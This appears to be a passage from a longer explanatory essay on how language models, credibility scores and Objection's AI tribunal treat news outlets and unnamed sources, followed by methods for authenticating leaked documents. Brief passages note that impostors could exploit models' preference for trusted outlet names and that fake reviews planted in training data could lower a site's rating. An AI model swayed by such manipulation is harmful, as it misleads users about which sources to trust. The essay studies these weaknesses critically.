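*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from six providers on real news outlets, which, unlike invented ones, have reputations. The study concerned AI agents, systems that search, select and summarise on a person's behalf. The researchers showed each model pairs of stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the text would choose every outlet about half the time. Larger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini and Microsoft's Phi-4, chose some outlets much more often than others, and they largely agreed on which. Some of the smallest models showed hardly any preference.

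Some of the models' preferences look sensible. They chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96 per cent of the time for papers on health and 19 per cent for papers on computer vision. Other results are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 per cent of the time under its own name but 53 per cent under its handle on X, @apfactcheck. Some models also responded differently to an outlet's age when the prompt gave its founding date instead of the number of years. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit such gaps by using a name that looks like a trusted one.

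Real articles vary in style and quality as well as in origin, so the team also tested the models on 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. Each model chose one of three articles per event. The choices changed substantially when the researchers revealed the outlets' names, with most models moving towards left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the names, the choices largely followed the labels, and right-leaning articles did well under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

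Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes made them favour certain sources more. Instructions worked well in a separate shopping task, where telling GPT-4.1 Nano to put price first raised its choice of the cheapest seller from 48 to 70 per cent. It is apparently easier to get a model to give weight to something a user names than to get it to disregard a reputation it has already learned.

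Citations follow the same pattern. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, built 1,340 questions about events of 2024 and gave five models one left-leaning and one right-leaning article on each. Human judges who looked at a sample of 50 found the two articles equally relevant in 94 per cent of cases. The models wrote an answer with citations, and the researchers measured the balance between the two sides:

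citation preference = (left citations − right citations) ÷ (all citations) × 100

A score of 0 means an even split. The five models scored between 5 and 11, and GPT-4o scored 9, meaning about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning article. This tilt is modest, and its cause matters more here than its direction. Removing the outlets' names made the tilt much smaller, and swapping the names between the articles almost exactly reversed it. GPT-4o identified an article's political side only 64 per cent of the time from the text alone, but in nearly every case from the outlet's name alone.

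Swapping names hardly changed the results of six conventional search methods, which rank pages by how well they match the question and scored between −3 and 2. The bias therefore seems to come from the language model that writes the answer. Instructions to be unbiased again failed and nearly always increased the bias.

Dai and colleagues advise against deleting source names as a fix, because a name is often the only thing on a page that separates careful journalism from an unverified site or a planted falsehood. They also warn that a publisher could gain exposure by putting its articles out under a name the models favor. Whistleblowers can legitimately do something similar by taking their evidence to a well-known newspaper. These models would probably give the hospital records more weight if such a newspaper published them, even if it printed the small site's story word for word. But the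 experiment compared only outlets prominent enough for AllSides to rate, so the gap between a national newspaper and an unknown site may be larger or smaller than the gaps it measured.

### Asking a model to rate an outlet

Some researchers ask models to rate sources directly instead of showing them conflicting stories. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, updated in February 2025, Yang and Menczer (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta only the web addresses of 7,523 news sites. The models had to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if they did not know the site. Yang and Menczer compared these ratings with the combined expert ratings from Lin and colleagues.

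The models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. On the sites that all nine rated, the average correlation was 0.79 between two models and 0.50 between a model and the experts, and no model exceeded 0.55 with the experts. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of each outlet from their training data, and that they agree because their developers collected much of the same text. If so, agreement among the nine models is closer to one opinion than to nine independent ones, and a hostile group could lower a site's rating by publishing fake reviews that end up in the training data.

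A second weakness is that models handle obscure sites poorly. Only 41 per cent of the sites received a rating from all nine models, and the models declined more often when a site was less popular. Among models from the same company, larger ones declined more often and smaller ones made more mistakes. Yang and Menczer checked 200 sites by hand and found that some models rated sites they could not identify or confused one site with another. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. For an exile outlet, it is better that a model declines to rate it than that the model guesses, but only if the software that receives the answer does not treat an unknown site as a bad one.

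Political leaning also affects the scores. Yang and Menczer compared the models' ratings of 2,683 US sites with the experts' ratings, and seven of the nine models rated left-leaning sites higher, relative to the experts, than right-leaning ones. Telling a model to answer as a political independent reduced the difference. Models can also be compared with non-experts. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, by Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, compares three models' ratings of 47 outlets with the opinions of surveyed political camps, which can show whose errors a model's errors resemble.

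A model given only a web address has to rely mostly on memory. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, the first version of *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave models the text of each outlet's homepage and asked them to judge its reliability and give reasons, without defining reliability in the prompt. The models gave reasons such as "neutral tone", "transparency" and "local news" for outlets they called reliable, and "sensationalism", "bias" and "conspiracy" for the others.

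These words resemble the criteria that human raters use, but NewsGuard's raters must find out whether a site corrects its errors and who owns it, which a homepage often does not show. Loru and colleagues suggest this may be why GPT-4o mini called 33 per cent of NewsGuard's reliable outlets unreliable. All three models they tested made this mistake substantially more often with right-leaning outlets than with others.

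The models also listed the words on each homepage that most influenced their verdict. For sites they rated unreliable, these often included "deep state", "big pharma", "censorship" and "unverified claims". The first two are fair warning signs, but a site about prisons in an authoritarian country can hardly avoid the word "censorship". Loru and colleagues note that "politics" was common on both reliable and unreliable sites, which suggests that the models react to how a page treats a subject as well as to the subject itself. The exile outlet might therefore pass if it wrote in the flat style of a news agency.

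The later version of the study tested whether the homepage mattered much. Given only the web address, Google's Gemini matched the experts' verdicts with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.78, against 0.86 when it had the page. OpenAI's model scored 0.77 without the page and 0.79 with it. The models had evidently learned most of their verdicts in training, and the reasons they gave may reflect what people usually write about bad websites more than what was on the page. The researchers then compared how models and people reach their verdicts in a structured evaluation. *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, Sapienza University's summary of that work, warns that apparent agreement with experts may hide a shift in which people hand over judgement itself.

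Asking a model which sources it trusts does not reliably predict what it will do with conflicting pages. *Whose Facts Win?* asked each of its 13 models directly about the credibility of 15 pairs of source types. In 139 of the 195 cases, the model's stated preference matched the direction of its behaviour but was significantly stronger, and in 38 it pointed the opposite way. Khan and colleagues also found that stated and observed rankings matched well for some models and poorly for others. An auditor who wants to know how a chatbot will treat the nurse's site therefore has to test it on the conflicting stories.

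All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. But larger models had stronger preferences for particular outlets in both Khan's and Dai's experiments, and Yang and Menczer found no steady gain in accuracy with size, so there is little reason to expect the preferences to fade as models grow.

### What chatbots cite when they search

Language models do not always favour institutions. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 39.4 per cent of its answers to voters' questions, and Google's AI in 55.6 per cent. Wikipedia supplied 12.3 per cent of the 3,481 links the chatbots cited.

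The likely explanation is that a model can favour a source only if the search has found it. The laboratory experiments gave the model both sides, but a working chatbot first runs a search, which may miss the ministry, the newspaper or the nurse. The search may also be unable to reach good reporting. *Voters are using AI to fact check*, a newsletter article, points out that several major news organisations block AI companies' software from their sites, so chatbots increasingly find pages whose owners want them to be found. It cites the testing firm Forum AI, which found that about 15 per cent of chatbot answers cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet.

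Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90 per cent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36 per cent contained at least one factual error. The 90 per cent figure combines all three kinds of failure, so it does not show how often the choice of sources was at fault.

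Sites that imitate a trusted type of source can benefit from this. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR, the US public radio network, on sites of unknown origin that posed as local newspapers in important races for the House of Representatives. ChatGPT used them in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. The disguise may have helped, since "local news" was among the phrases that models associated with reliable outlets in Loru's study. But ChatGPT may instead have used the sites because its search found few other pages about those races. The difference between the two companies suggests that developers can limit the use of such sites.

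The Ballot Brief, the one-person election site whose errors chatbots repeated, had no famous name or official standing and did not pretend to. According to Chua, it had citations and a layout that suited AI systems. The nurse's site could benefit in the same way by setting out the hospital records clearly and linking to each one, but so could a site presenting forged records.

Press attention did not correct every chatbot. After the Washington Post's article appeared in October 2026, Microsoft's Copilot cited the site less, but Anthropic's chatbot cited it more. ChatGPT was already citing it less.

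## How are stories that rest on unnamed sources scored?

Scoring systems tend to mark down stories that rest on unnamed sources. Objection, the startup that ruled on published statements for a fee, went furthest, ranking untraceable sources below every other kind of evidence. Much of the support for an anonymously sourced story comes from checks the newsroom makes before publication, which neither readers nor software can see in the article.

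### What a newsroom checks

A reporter who promises a source anonymity usually still has to tell an editor who the source is. SAN, an American news site, lets its reporters use unnamed sources only for vital information they cannot get elsewhere, and only if the reporter and an editor both know the name, according to its article *This startup wants AI to police the media*. Chris Vlasto, who headed the investigations unit at ABC News, told SAN that the network's lawyers and standards team also vet such stories and require corroborating evidence. Salon's *Thiel-backed AI project to block bad press looks like a bust* adds that editors consider what the source might want and weigh the claim against known facts.

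The editor in the nurse's case could check the nurse's account against the staff rota to see who was on the ward in the weeks when the patients died. The editor could also ask whether the nurse is in a dispute with a manager, and ring a doctor who has no reason to repeat the nurse's version. The published story might then refer to "a member of the clinical staff", because "a night nurse on the ward" could narrow the possible sources to three people.

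The Society of Professional Journalists, a US professional body, covers anonymous sources in its Code of Ethics, last revised in 2014. Under the code, reporters should consider a source's motives before promising anonymity. They should reserve the promise for people who may face danger, retribution or other harm and who have information that is not available elsewhere, and they should tell readers why they made it. The code is voluntary, so newsrooms decide whether to follow it.

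A program that reads only the published page has much less information. Santa Clara University (2025) teaches students to use a news story's wording to label each source as a named person, a named organisation, an unnamed group of people, an anonymous source or a document. Under that scheme, an unnamed nurse whom an editor has met and one whom a reporter invented get the same label, "anonymous source". A program can also check whether the story explains how the source knows the information, which NewsGuard asks for, but a reporter who invents a nurse can invent a good explanation.

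Readers of a story with unnamed sources largely rely on the editor's word, so the outlet's past accuracy matters more than it does for a story about a published budget. That is a good argument for source credibility scores, but it doesn't help a new site like the nurse's.

### How Objection worked

Aron D'Souza, an Australian lawyer, launched Objection on 15 April 2026 with money from the technology investors Peter Thiel and Balaji Srinivasan. D'Souza and Thiel had worked together before on the wrestler Hulk Hogan's privacy suit against the gossip site Gawker, on which Thiel secretly spent $10 million. In 2016 a jury award of $140 million in the case drove Gawker into bankruptcy. D'Souza has described the case as proof that facts still matter if someone enforces them. But nobody disputed that the sex tape Gawker published was real, as Dawes (2026) points out in *Peter Thiel is building a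 parallel justice system*, so a tribunal that ruled only on truth would have had to find for Gawker.

Anyone could pay Objection to challenge a published statement, including a competitor or a stranger to the story. Most reports gave a starting price of $2,000. Ward-Brennan reported a range of $2,000 to $10,000 in *Meet the startup backed by Peter Thiel*, while The Intercept found prices from $2,500 to $5,000 on different parts of Objection's website. D'Souza promised a result in about half a week.

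Objection's *Objector FAQ* describes the steps. The customer, called the objector, picks an article, identifies a statement that seems false and pays. The objector may invite the author to respond, and may refuse any correction, retraction or apology the author offers. Investigators then gather evidence. Objection said they included former FBI and CIA officers and investigative journalists. After a countdown, an "AI tribunal" rules on the statement and the file becomes public.

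The tribunal consisted of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral. According to the company's account, quoted in Oligarch Watch's *An oligarch’s dystopian scheme to discredit journalism with AI*, some models argued each side, others cross-examined, and a neutral group weighed the result. The company said that using models from different makers "cancels blind spots". That is doubtful, because models from different companies seemed to share many mistakes when Yang and Menczer tested them.

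D'Souza also cited research by two University of Chicago legal scholars in which a model followed precedent far more consistently than human judges did. The scholars rejected the idea that this made the model a better judge. Following precedent is also a different task from working out whether a nurse is telling the truth.

The process had one advantage over a bare number. Objection promises in *Understanding the Verdict Categories* that each verdict will come with its reasoning, an assessment of every piece of evidence and the full transcript of the models' deliberation, so a reporter who lost could see why.

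### Where an unnamed source ranked

Objection graded evidence by how close it was to the event. Documents, court filings, emails and transaction records ranked highest, and anonymous sources "lacking a traceable origin" ranked lowest. D'Souza told Ward-Brennan that an anonymous source counted "as low as a rumour", because nobody else could replicate the information.

Closeness to the event should favour the nurse, who was on the ward, over a press officer who was not. The nurse would rank last only because the company could not trace the claim to a person. The editor could, but Objection's *Glossary* requires evidence to be attributable and open to inspection, and an interview with someone whose name the editor won't disclose is neither.

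The burden of proof made this worse, because it fell on the author and objectors did not have to submit any evidence. In a US court, by contrast, a public official who sues over a news story has to prove that it is false. If the hospital paid for a challenge, the reporter would have to prove the under-reporting without the witness. The likely verdict would be "insufficient evidence", under which, according to the company, neither side clearly wins or loses. The company did not explain how that fits with a burden of proof on the author, since a party that fails to meet its burden normally loses.

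Objection used its verdicts to score each reporter on an Honor Index, so it scored source credibility as well as individual claims. According to Objection's *Honor Index*, the score runs from 0 to 1,000 and reflects accuracy, sourcing quality and good-faith participation. Ward-Brennan reported a plan to give every journalist in the world a live rating that would fall when they used anonymous sources, clickbait, or emotive or politicised language. Under that plan, a reporter would lose points for the nurse's story even if nobody challenged it.

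Reporters who refused to take part would also lose points. Objection's *How It Works* warns that silence "carries reputational consequences", and a sample score card that Oligarch Watch examined deducted points from reporters who did not cooperate. The same help page says the company does not decide what is true "based on who said it", but the glossary lists "historical credibility signals" among the things the tribunal weighs. A reporter who had lost one case over an unnamed source could therefore start the next at a disadvantage.

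### The Amazon story and the anonymous investigator

One of Objection's early cases was against Hannah Broughton of the Mirror, a British tabloid. Broughton had written that Amazon workers had to keep working around a dead colleague and were told "don't look". The claim came from The Western Edge, an investigative outlet, which the Mirror had credited. The Intercept found that Objection's evidence file contained other rewrites of the story, including one from People magazine, but not the original.

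D'Souza answered that repeating a claim is no defence in defamation law. He was right about the law, but a case about whether the claim was true should have started with the reporters who had spoken to the workers. The rewrites were a poor substitute because they added no evidence. They could still have swayed the tribunal, since language models tend to favour repeated claims.

The investigator on the case was "anonymous". D'Souza told The Intercept that a rich and powerful person might try to bribe an investigator, and promised to publish the name when the case ended. Objection told users that "Anonymous participation is not allowed", and said in its guidance for investigators that all submissions were "internally attributable". The company therefore knew who the investigator was but withheld the name from the public. A newsroom does the same for a confidential source, although the investigator's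 secrecy was temporary and an investigator weighs evidence instead of supplying it. Still, if the company thought the risk of a bribe justified hiding a name, it could hardly treat a source's fear of being fired as an excuse.

Objection sometimes ruled in favour of accusers, as when it found that sexual abuse had taken place at a Christian summer camp in Missouri. It also ruled that the podcaster Joe Rogan had not recommended livestock dewormer as a treatment for Covid-19. In another case, after what Oligarch Watch described as weeks of research, one model concluded with only 89 per cent confidence that Brigitte Macron, the wife of the French president, is not a man, although the claim that she is one is a baseless conspiracy theory.

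More than two weeks after the launch, Oligarch Watch reported that the company's own staff had started every case it was investigating in public. But Michael Sackler, a film financier and an heir to the family behind Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, had already paid to challenge a five-year-old profile of him. On 21 April, Gary Baum of The Hollywood Reporter received an email warning that the outcome would affect his Honor Index, according to the passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Peter Thiel-Backed Tribunal Is Putting Journalists on Trial*. Baum's editors stood by the article.

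The company took the site down in late May, soon after D'Souza's interview with The Intercept. D'Souza blamed strong demand, saying customers wanted more complex investigations and would pay much more for them. On the holding page, the company promised a rebuild for "an epistemic and primary sourced future". In June D'Souza confirmed to Novara Media that the company planned to relaunch the site after "significant retooling". On 12 June *The website putting journalists on trial* (Roush, 2026) quoted Baum's article, which mentioned dozens of cases on the docket. On 5 September *Peter Thiel e il «tecnotribunale» che scheda i giornalisti con l'algoritmo* (Cosul Cuffaro, 2026) described a homepage with two eyes staring at the visitor. The holding page in May had shown a painted woman's shifting eyes, so the site had probably not relaunched by 5 September.

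### Unnamed accusers and power

D'Souza calls anonymous sources one of the greatest "power asymmetries" in the modern world. A person accused by an unnamed source cannot question the accuser, look for a grudge or show that the accuser was somewhere else that day. A libel suit takes years and costs more than most people have. He adds that scientists submit their work to peer review and don't use anonymous sources, and he sees no reason for journalism to have a lower standard.

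The complaint has some merit. In 1980 the Washington Post published Janet Cooke's story about an unnamed eight-year-old heroin addict. Her editors never learned who the boy was, and the story won a Pulitzer Prize before Cooke admitted she had invented him. Vlasto defends the careful use of unnamed sources, but he now also advises clients and says anonymous accusers can destroy their reputations in seconds. He thinks the danger is greatest on social media, which lacks a newsroom's safeguards.

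When an outlet publishes claims from unnamed sources, the accused can hold the outlet responsible. In April 2026 Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, sued The Atlantic and its reporter Sarah Fitzpatrick for $250 million over an article alleging heavy drinking and unexplained absences, which he denies. The article relied on more than two dozen unnamed people. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told SAN that the public would not get such reporting without protection for sources. Two dozen people who each saw something make a much stronger case than one, but two dozen who heard the same office gossip do not, and only the reporter can tell which kind of sources they are.

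D'Souza's choice of victims also weakens his argument. He told Baum that "many journalists are more powerful than billionaires", and described his ideal customer as someone with "low distribution but high wealth", like Sackler. Such a person may find it hard to answer a story in public, but can afford lawyers and publicists. The Intercept, by contrast, compares a whistleblower with a company that is worth $300 billion and has its own sophisticated surveillance tools. A private citizen wronged by a tabloid deserves D'Souza's sympathy more than billionaires or the head of the FBI do.

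If anything, the comparison with science supports the newsrooms. Peer reviewers are usually anonymous to the scientists whose work they judge. Medical researchers do not publish their patients' names, but a hospital keeps a list so that an inspector can check that the patients exist. An editor handles a confidential source in a similar way. A rival newspaper can also look for a second witness, much as another team can repeat a drug trial with new patients.

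Press-freedom advocates worry most that sources will stay silent. D'Souza told TechCrunch, a technology news site, that he was not trying to silence whistleblowers, but when SAN asked whether Objection could deter them, he did not deny it. "It's better to go on the record," he said. Considering the case of an Iranian dissident whose life would be at risk, he said he admired people with the courage to speak publicly. This seems the weakest part of his case, because a rule that credits only people brave enough to be named would lose most of what frightened people know, whether or not it is true.

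Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the system a recipe for chilling the press and sending mobs after journalists, though she doubted anyone would take its verdicts seriously. Chris Mattei, a civil rights and defamation lawyer, told Novara Media that it resembled a "protection racket for the rich and powerful". The Daily Beast's *Why Trump’s Weird Billionaire Pal Is a Threat to Press Freedoms* argued that the existence of the process was enough to do harm, because each challenge would take up a reporter's time and warn sources of trouble. A Salon article argued that journalists could ignore the verdicts, which did not bind anyone who refused to take part.

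That last point depends on reporters being free to refuse. Objection urged its customers to make reporters sign an arbitration agreement before an interview, which would make a later verdict binding. A reporter who wanted the hospital director's response to the nurse's records might then have to accept the tribunal first. Objection was open too briefly to show whether scores like these silence anyone.

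### Uploading the name

To address the low rank of unnamed sources, D'Souza proposed that journalists upload the sources' identifying information to Objection's AI system. The system would assess the material, and the company might issue a certificate that the reporter could use the source "in a certain way". He told TechCrunch that the verification would be "fully trustless", meaning that nobody would have to take the company's word.

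An outside check could do some good, since a newsroom that badly wants a story may go easy on its own source. The certificate would have stopped Cooke, who had no real source to verify. It could also let a new site with no reputation, such as the nurse's, show that its source exists.

The drawback is that a second organisation then holds the name. Before the upload, an employer trying to identify the nurse would have to get the name from the reporter or the editor. Afterwards, the employer could also hire a hacker, seek a court order against the company, or approach a member of its staff. Depending on how the company ran its tribunal, the name might also pass through the systems of five AI firms. Many US states have shield laws that protect reporters from having to name sources, but it is far from clear that those laws would cover a startup that rates reporters. The startup's investors and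 customers include people whom journalists investigate.

Uploading the name without the source's consent would also break the reporter's promise of confidentiality, and in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect a newspaper from a lawsuit over such a breach. A source who did consent would be trusting strangers, and the most frightened people, who most need protection, would be the least likely to agree.

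A certificate confirming that the nurse exists and works on the ward also would not establish that the nurse counted the deaths correctly.

### How often unnamed sources are wrong

Nobody has a good figure for how often stories with unnamed sources prove false. Outsiders cannot ask a hidden source what happened, and counting published corrections misses errors that nobody could prove. A denial from the subject of a story is not reliable evidence either. Vlasto told SAN that the White House attacked his 1998 reporting on Bill Clinton and Monica Lewinsky, which relied on an unnamed source and was true.

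Business news provides some indirect evidence on how accurate unnamed sources are, because readers can later check whether a reported merger happened. *Rumor Has It* (Kenneth Ahern and Denis Sosyura, 2015) examined some 500 merger rumours in the press and found that about a third came true. Such stories usually rest on unnamed sources. The rate probably understates how often the sources were right, since companies can hold real talks and then abandon them. Bankers who leak merger talks may also be trying to push up a share price, so the rate is weak evidence about whistleblowers such as nurses.

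The study found that reporters with more experience, specialised education and expertise in the industry were more accurate, and that stories in vague language were less accurate. A scoring program could check the reporter's background and how specific the story is, which would work better than deducting a fixed amount for every unnamed source.

Readers generally find stories with anonymous sources less credible. Miglena Sternadori and Esther Thorson reported this effect in *Anonymous Sources Harm Credibility of All Stories* (2009), and Ivanka Pjesivac and Rachel Rui (2014) found it among both Americans and Chinese. Ron Smith's earlier study had a more cautious title, *Impact of Unnamed Sources on Credibility Not Certain* (2007). In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 82 per cent of US adults accepted that journalists may sometimes use anonymous sources, but most of them approved only in special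 cases.

These studies measure belief, so they cannot show whether readers' doubts are justified. They do suggest that an automated penalty may lead readers to discount a story twice for the same missing name. A reader may trust the nurse's story less because of the low score beside it, and less again on reaching the words "who asked not to be named".

### Watergate and the Newsweek retraction

In June 1972 police arrested five burglars in the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington. Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein of the Washington Post reported that the burglary was connected to President Richard Nixon's re-election campaign, and the White House denied it. Their most famous source, Mark Felt of the FBI, would probably have lost his job if he had spoken openly. Nixon resigned in August 1974, after his own tape recordings showed that he had taken part in the cover-up.

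In May 2005 Newsweek magazine reported that US military investigators had found that interrogators at the Guantánamo Bay prison flushed a Qur'an down a toilet. Its source was a government official whom the reporters had found reliable. Riots followed in Afghanistan, and at least 15 people died. The official then said he could no longer be sure he had seen the claim in the investigators' report, and Newsweek retracted the story.

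Newsweek's story looks as good as the Post's if only the sources are compared. Both sources held senior positions, had access to secret information and had been right before. Newsweek may even have been stricter about identity, since Ben Bradlee, the Post's editor, did not learn Felt's name until after Nixon had resigned. A certificate from Objection would have verified both men, and without certificates Objection would have ranked both next to rumour.

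The Post's reporting was better corroborated than Newsweek's. Felt mostly confirmed what the reporters had found elsewhere or guided their reporting, and the Post wanted at least two sources for serious accusations. In August 1972 it reported that a $25,000 cheque meant for Nixon's campaign had ended up in a burglar's bank account, which anyone with the bank records could verify. Newsweek relied on one man's memory of a document that the magazine had not seen. Its reporters also showed a draft to a Pentagon official, who objected to a different passage, and they took his silence on the Qur'an claim as a sign that the claim was correct.

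The Post made the same mistake once. In October 1972 Bernstein told a Justice Department lawyer that he would count to ten and treat the story as confirmed if the lawyer was still on the line. The lawyer misunderstood and stayed on. The Post reported that a former campaign treasurer had told a grand jury that Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, controlled a secret fund. Haldeman did control it, but the treasurer had not told the grand jury so, and the White House used the error to attack all of the paper's reporting. The rest of the story held up because so much of it was based on records and other witnesses. The nurse's editor has hospital records that can support the story in the same way, if they are genuine.

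## How are leaked documents judged?

A leaked document can be strong evidence from a weak source, so the document's score and the source's score may differ. The nurse has no public name or track record, the site that ran the story is new, and the ministry denies the story. But the hospital records list patients, dates and causes of death, which outsiders can check. Objection ranked documents at the top of its evidence scale and untraceable people at the bottom, and the nurse's file fits both categories.

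How much the source should count depends on how easily a forger can pass the checks:

odds that a document is genuine after passing = odds before × (share of genuine documents that pass ÷ share of forgeries that pass)

Suppose an editor expects one in ten files from strangers to be genuine, and one in two from an established contact. Nine in ten genuine documents pass the editor's check, as do 2 per cent of clumsy forgeries and 60 per cent of skilled ones. These figures are invented for illustration.

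| Chance that the file is genuine | From a stranger | From an established contact |
|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 10% | 50% |
| After passing, if forgers are clumsy | 83% | 98% |
| After passing, if forgers are skilled | 14% | 60% |

When a leaked document passes a check that forgeries seldom pass, this makes up for most of the disadvantage of coming from an unknown source. If forgeries usually pass the check too, the editor still has to rely on the source almost as much as before. A source credibility score rates only the source and doesn't include the results of these checks.

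### Checking a document without trusting the leaker

Email is the easiest kind of document to authenticate because many mail servers sign the messages they send. The signing system, DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), lets a receiving server detect whether anyone altered a message on the way. Suppose the nurse's file includes an email in which a hospital doctor sent the monthly list of deaths to a regional health office. If the hospital's server signed the email, the health office's server could check whether it was altered on the way.

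*How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered* (Levine, 2016), a mailing-list thread on cryptography, outlines what the hospital's server would have done. It ran the body of the message through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if a single character does. It then hashed that code together with the important headers, which usually include the sender and date, and signed the result with a private key. The matching public key is published in the internet's address records. An editor with the complete message can repeat the calculation and compare the results. If they match, nobody has changed the signed parts since the server signed them, even if the leaker is dishonest.

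The thread concerned emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, and published by WikiLeaks. Levine tested a couple of them and found their signatures valid. *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered* shows that changing the date on one email from 2015 to 2016 made its signature fail. According to the blog Cryptography Engineering (2020), WikiLeaks displayed the signature status of every email, and the Associated Press later used the same method on leaked emails involving a Russian lawyer.

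ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, used a related signature in 2017 to check emails from Marc Kasowitz, one of President Trump's lawyers. Kasowitz's law firm did not sign its mail, but Google added its own signature when the messages reached the recipient's Gmail account. The newsroom needed the original message as an attachment, because ordinary forwarding strips out the headers that carry the signature. Screenshots and printouts can't be checked this way because they also lack those headers.

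ProPublica warns that a valid signature cannot show who typed a message, or whether someone had hacked the sending server. Callas (2016), one of DKIM's designers, pointed out in the same thread that the signature belongs to the organisation that runs the mail system. A legitimate user may be able to forge a colleague's message and still get it signed. Another participant noted that an intruder who stole the signing key could write and backdate anything. Levine replied that the thieves had taken over Podesta's account and that nothing suggested a breach of Gmail itself. In the nurse's case, the doctor's email would be hard for a stranger to forge but easier for someone in the hospital's IT department.

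An invalid signature does not prove whether an email is genuine. Some servers add or remove a space in transit, which invalidates the signature, and organisations replace their keys, so old emails often fail the check. Mail that never leaves the hospital's own system may have no signature. A program that deducted points for a failed signature would therefore lower the scores of many genuine leaks.

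In a post on his blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green asks Google to publish its old email signing keys so that thieves can no longer use signatures to prove that stolen mail is real. Anyone could then forge an old signature, so whistleblowers would lose this proof too.

The raw email can also identify the nurse, because its headers record which mailbox received it. If the site posts the file so that readers can check the signature, the hospital can see whose copy leaked. The editor can avoid this by having a trusted outside expert examine the file and publish only the result, but readers then have to trust the expert.

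Other files contain metadata, such as the author's username, the time of the last edit, or the model of the camera. These details can expose a careless forger, but they are weak evidence of authenticity. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), notes that anyone can easily edit metadata that carries no signature. A spreadsheet whose properties name the hospital's records office may come from that office or from a forger who typed in its name. A careful newsroom also deletes metadata before publishing, to protect the source.

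It is harder to fake a document that matches known records. The editor can check the patients' names against death notices, the ward numbers against a floor plan, and the layout against an older record that a patient obtained lawfully. Forgers often get such details wrong. In 2004 CBS News broadcast memos, supposedly from the early 1970s, that criticised George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard. Bloggers noticed that the memos looked like pages typed in Microsoft Word with its standard settings. Within two weeks CBS conceded that it could not authenticate them, and its source admitted misleading the network about where he got them.

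The comparison is only as reliable as the known records. When the German magazine Stern bought what it took to be Adolf Hitler's diaries, handwriting experts found that they matched other samples attributed to Hitler, but some of those samples also came from the diaries' forger, Konrad Kujau. Laboratory tests in 1983 found that the volumes contained materials that manufacturers began using only after the war.

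Generative AI makes comparing documents' appearance much less useful. Young and colleagues cite an article on how well one of OpenAI's image generators produces fraudulent documents. A forger could now use software to copy the typeface, form and stamps, and to write forty consistent patient notes. Young and colleagues also expect "compositional deepfakes", in which a forger weaves real and staged events into a convincing false history. An editor should therefore give little weight to how well the nurse's files agree with each other. It is still strong evidence if they match records the forger could not have written, such as a public death register, unless the forger copied details from the register.

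The editor can also ask the people named in the records. A dead patient's family can say whether the date is right, and the doctor can say whether the email is real. In 2017, Donald Trump Jr. confirmed that one set of emails was real by tweeting them himself. But a doctor may have a duty of confidentiality, or may lie to keep a job, and a refusal to comment does not confirm that a record is real.

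Asking the institution whether a document is genuine can endanger the source. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, sent a classified report on Russian hacking to The Intercept. A reporter showed officials a copy to check it. According to an FBI affidavit, officials saw creases that suggested someone had printed it, found that six people had, and that one of them, Winner, had emailed the outlet from a work computer. A judge sentenced her to more than five years in prison. It would be safer for the nurse's editor to read the hospital a few figures and ask whether they are correct than to show it the page.

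### Real files with forgeries inside

Checking a few documents does not authenticate the rest. *Tainted Leaks* (2017), a report by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes an operation that relied on editors assuming that it does. In October 2016 hackers tricked David Satter, an American journalist and critic of the Russian government, into entering his password on a fake Google page. About two weeks later CyberBerkut, a self-described group of pro-Russian activists, published documents from his account. Citizen Lab obtained the originals from Satter and compared them with the published versions. Several files showed no sign of tampering, but someone had rewritten one.

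The original was a report on a project at Radio Liberty, a US government-funded broadcaster. It listed 14 articles, while the published version listed 24. Almost all the additions were genuine articles by other outlets, mostly about corruption around President Vladimir Putin, and several featured the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The forger also deleted references to Radio Liberty, so that the list looked like a secret programme to pay for attacks on Putin. Russian state media reported the altered version as evidence of a CIA plot.

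This document would have passed many of the usual checks. Satter was a real person, hackers had stolen from him, the project existed, and a reporter could have found most of the added articles online. Only comparison with the original exposed the changes. CyberBerkut had posted the report as screenshots, which contain no metadata from the original file. If it had published the raw email with the report attached, a signature covering the whole message would have failed verification because of the edit.

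Citizen Lab also examined files from the Open Society Foundations, a grant-making network that the financier George Soros founded. CyberBerkut released altered versions in 2015, and a second site, DC Leaks, later released unaltered copies of some of the same files. The forgers inserted Navalny's foundation into a budget and put a sum of money in the approval-date column. In another file, they changed "site" to "sites" but left "an" in front of it. Language software would probably catch both errors today.

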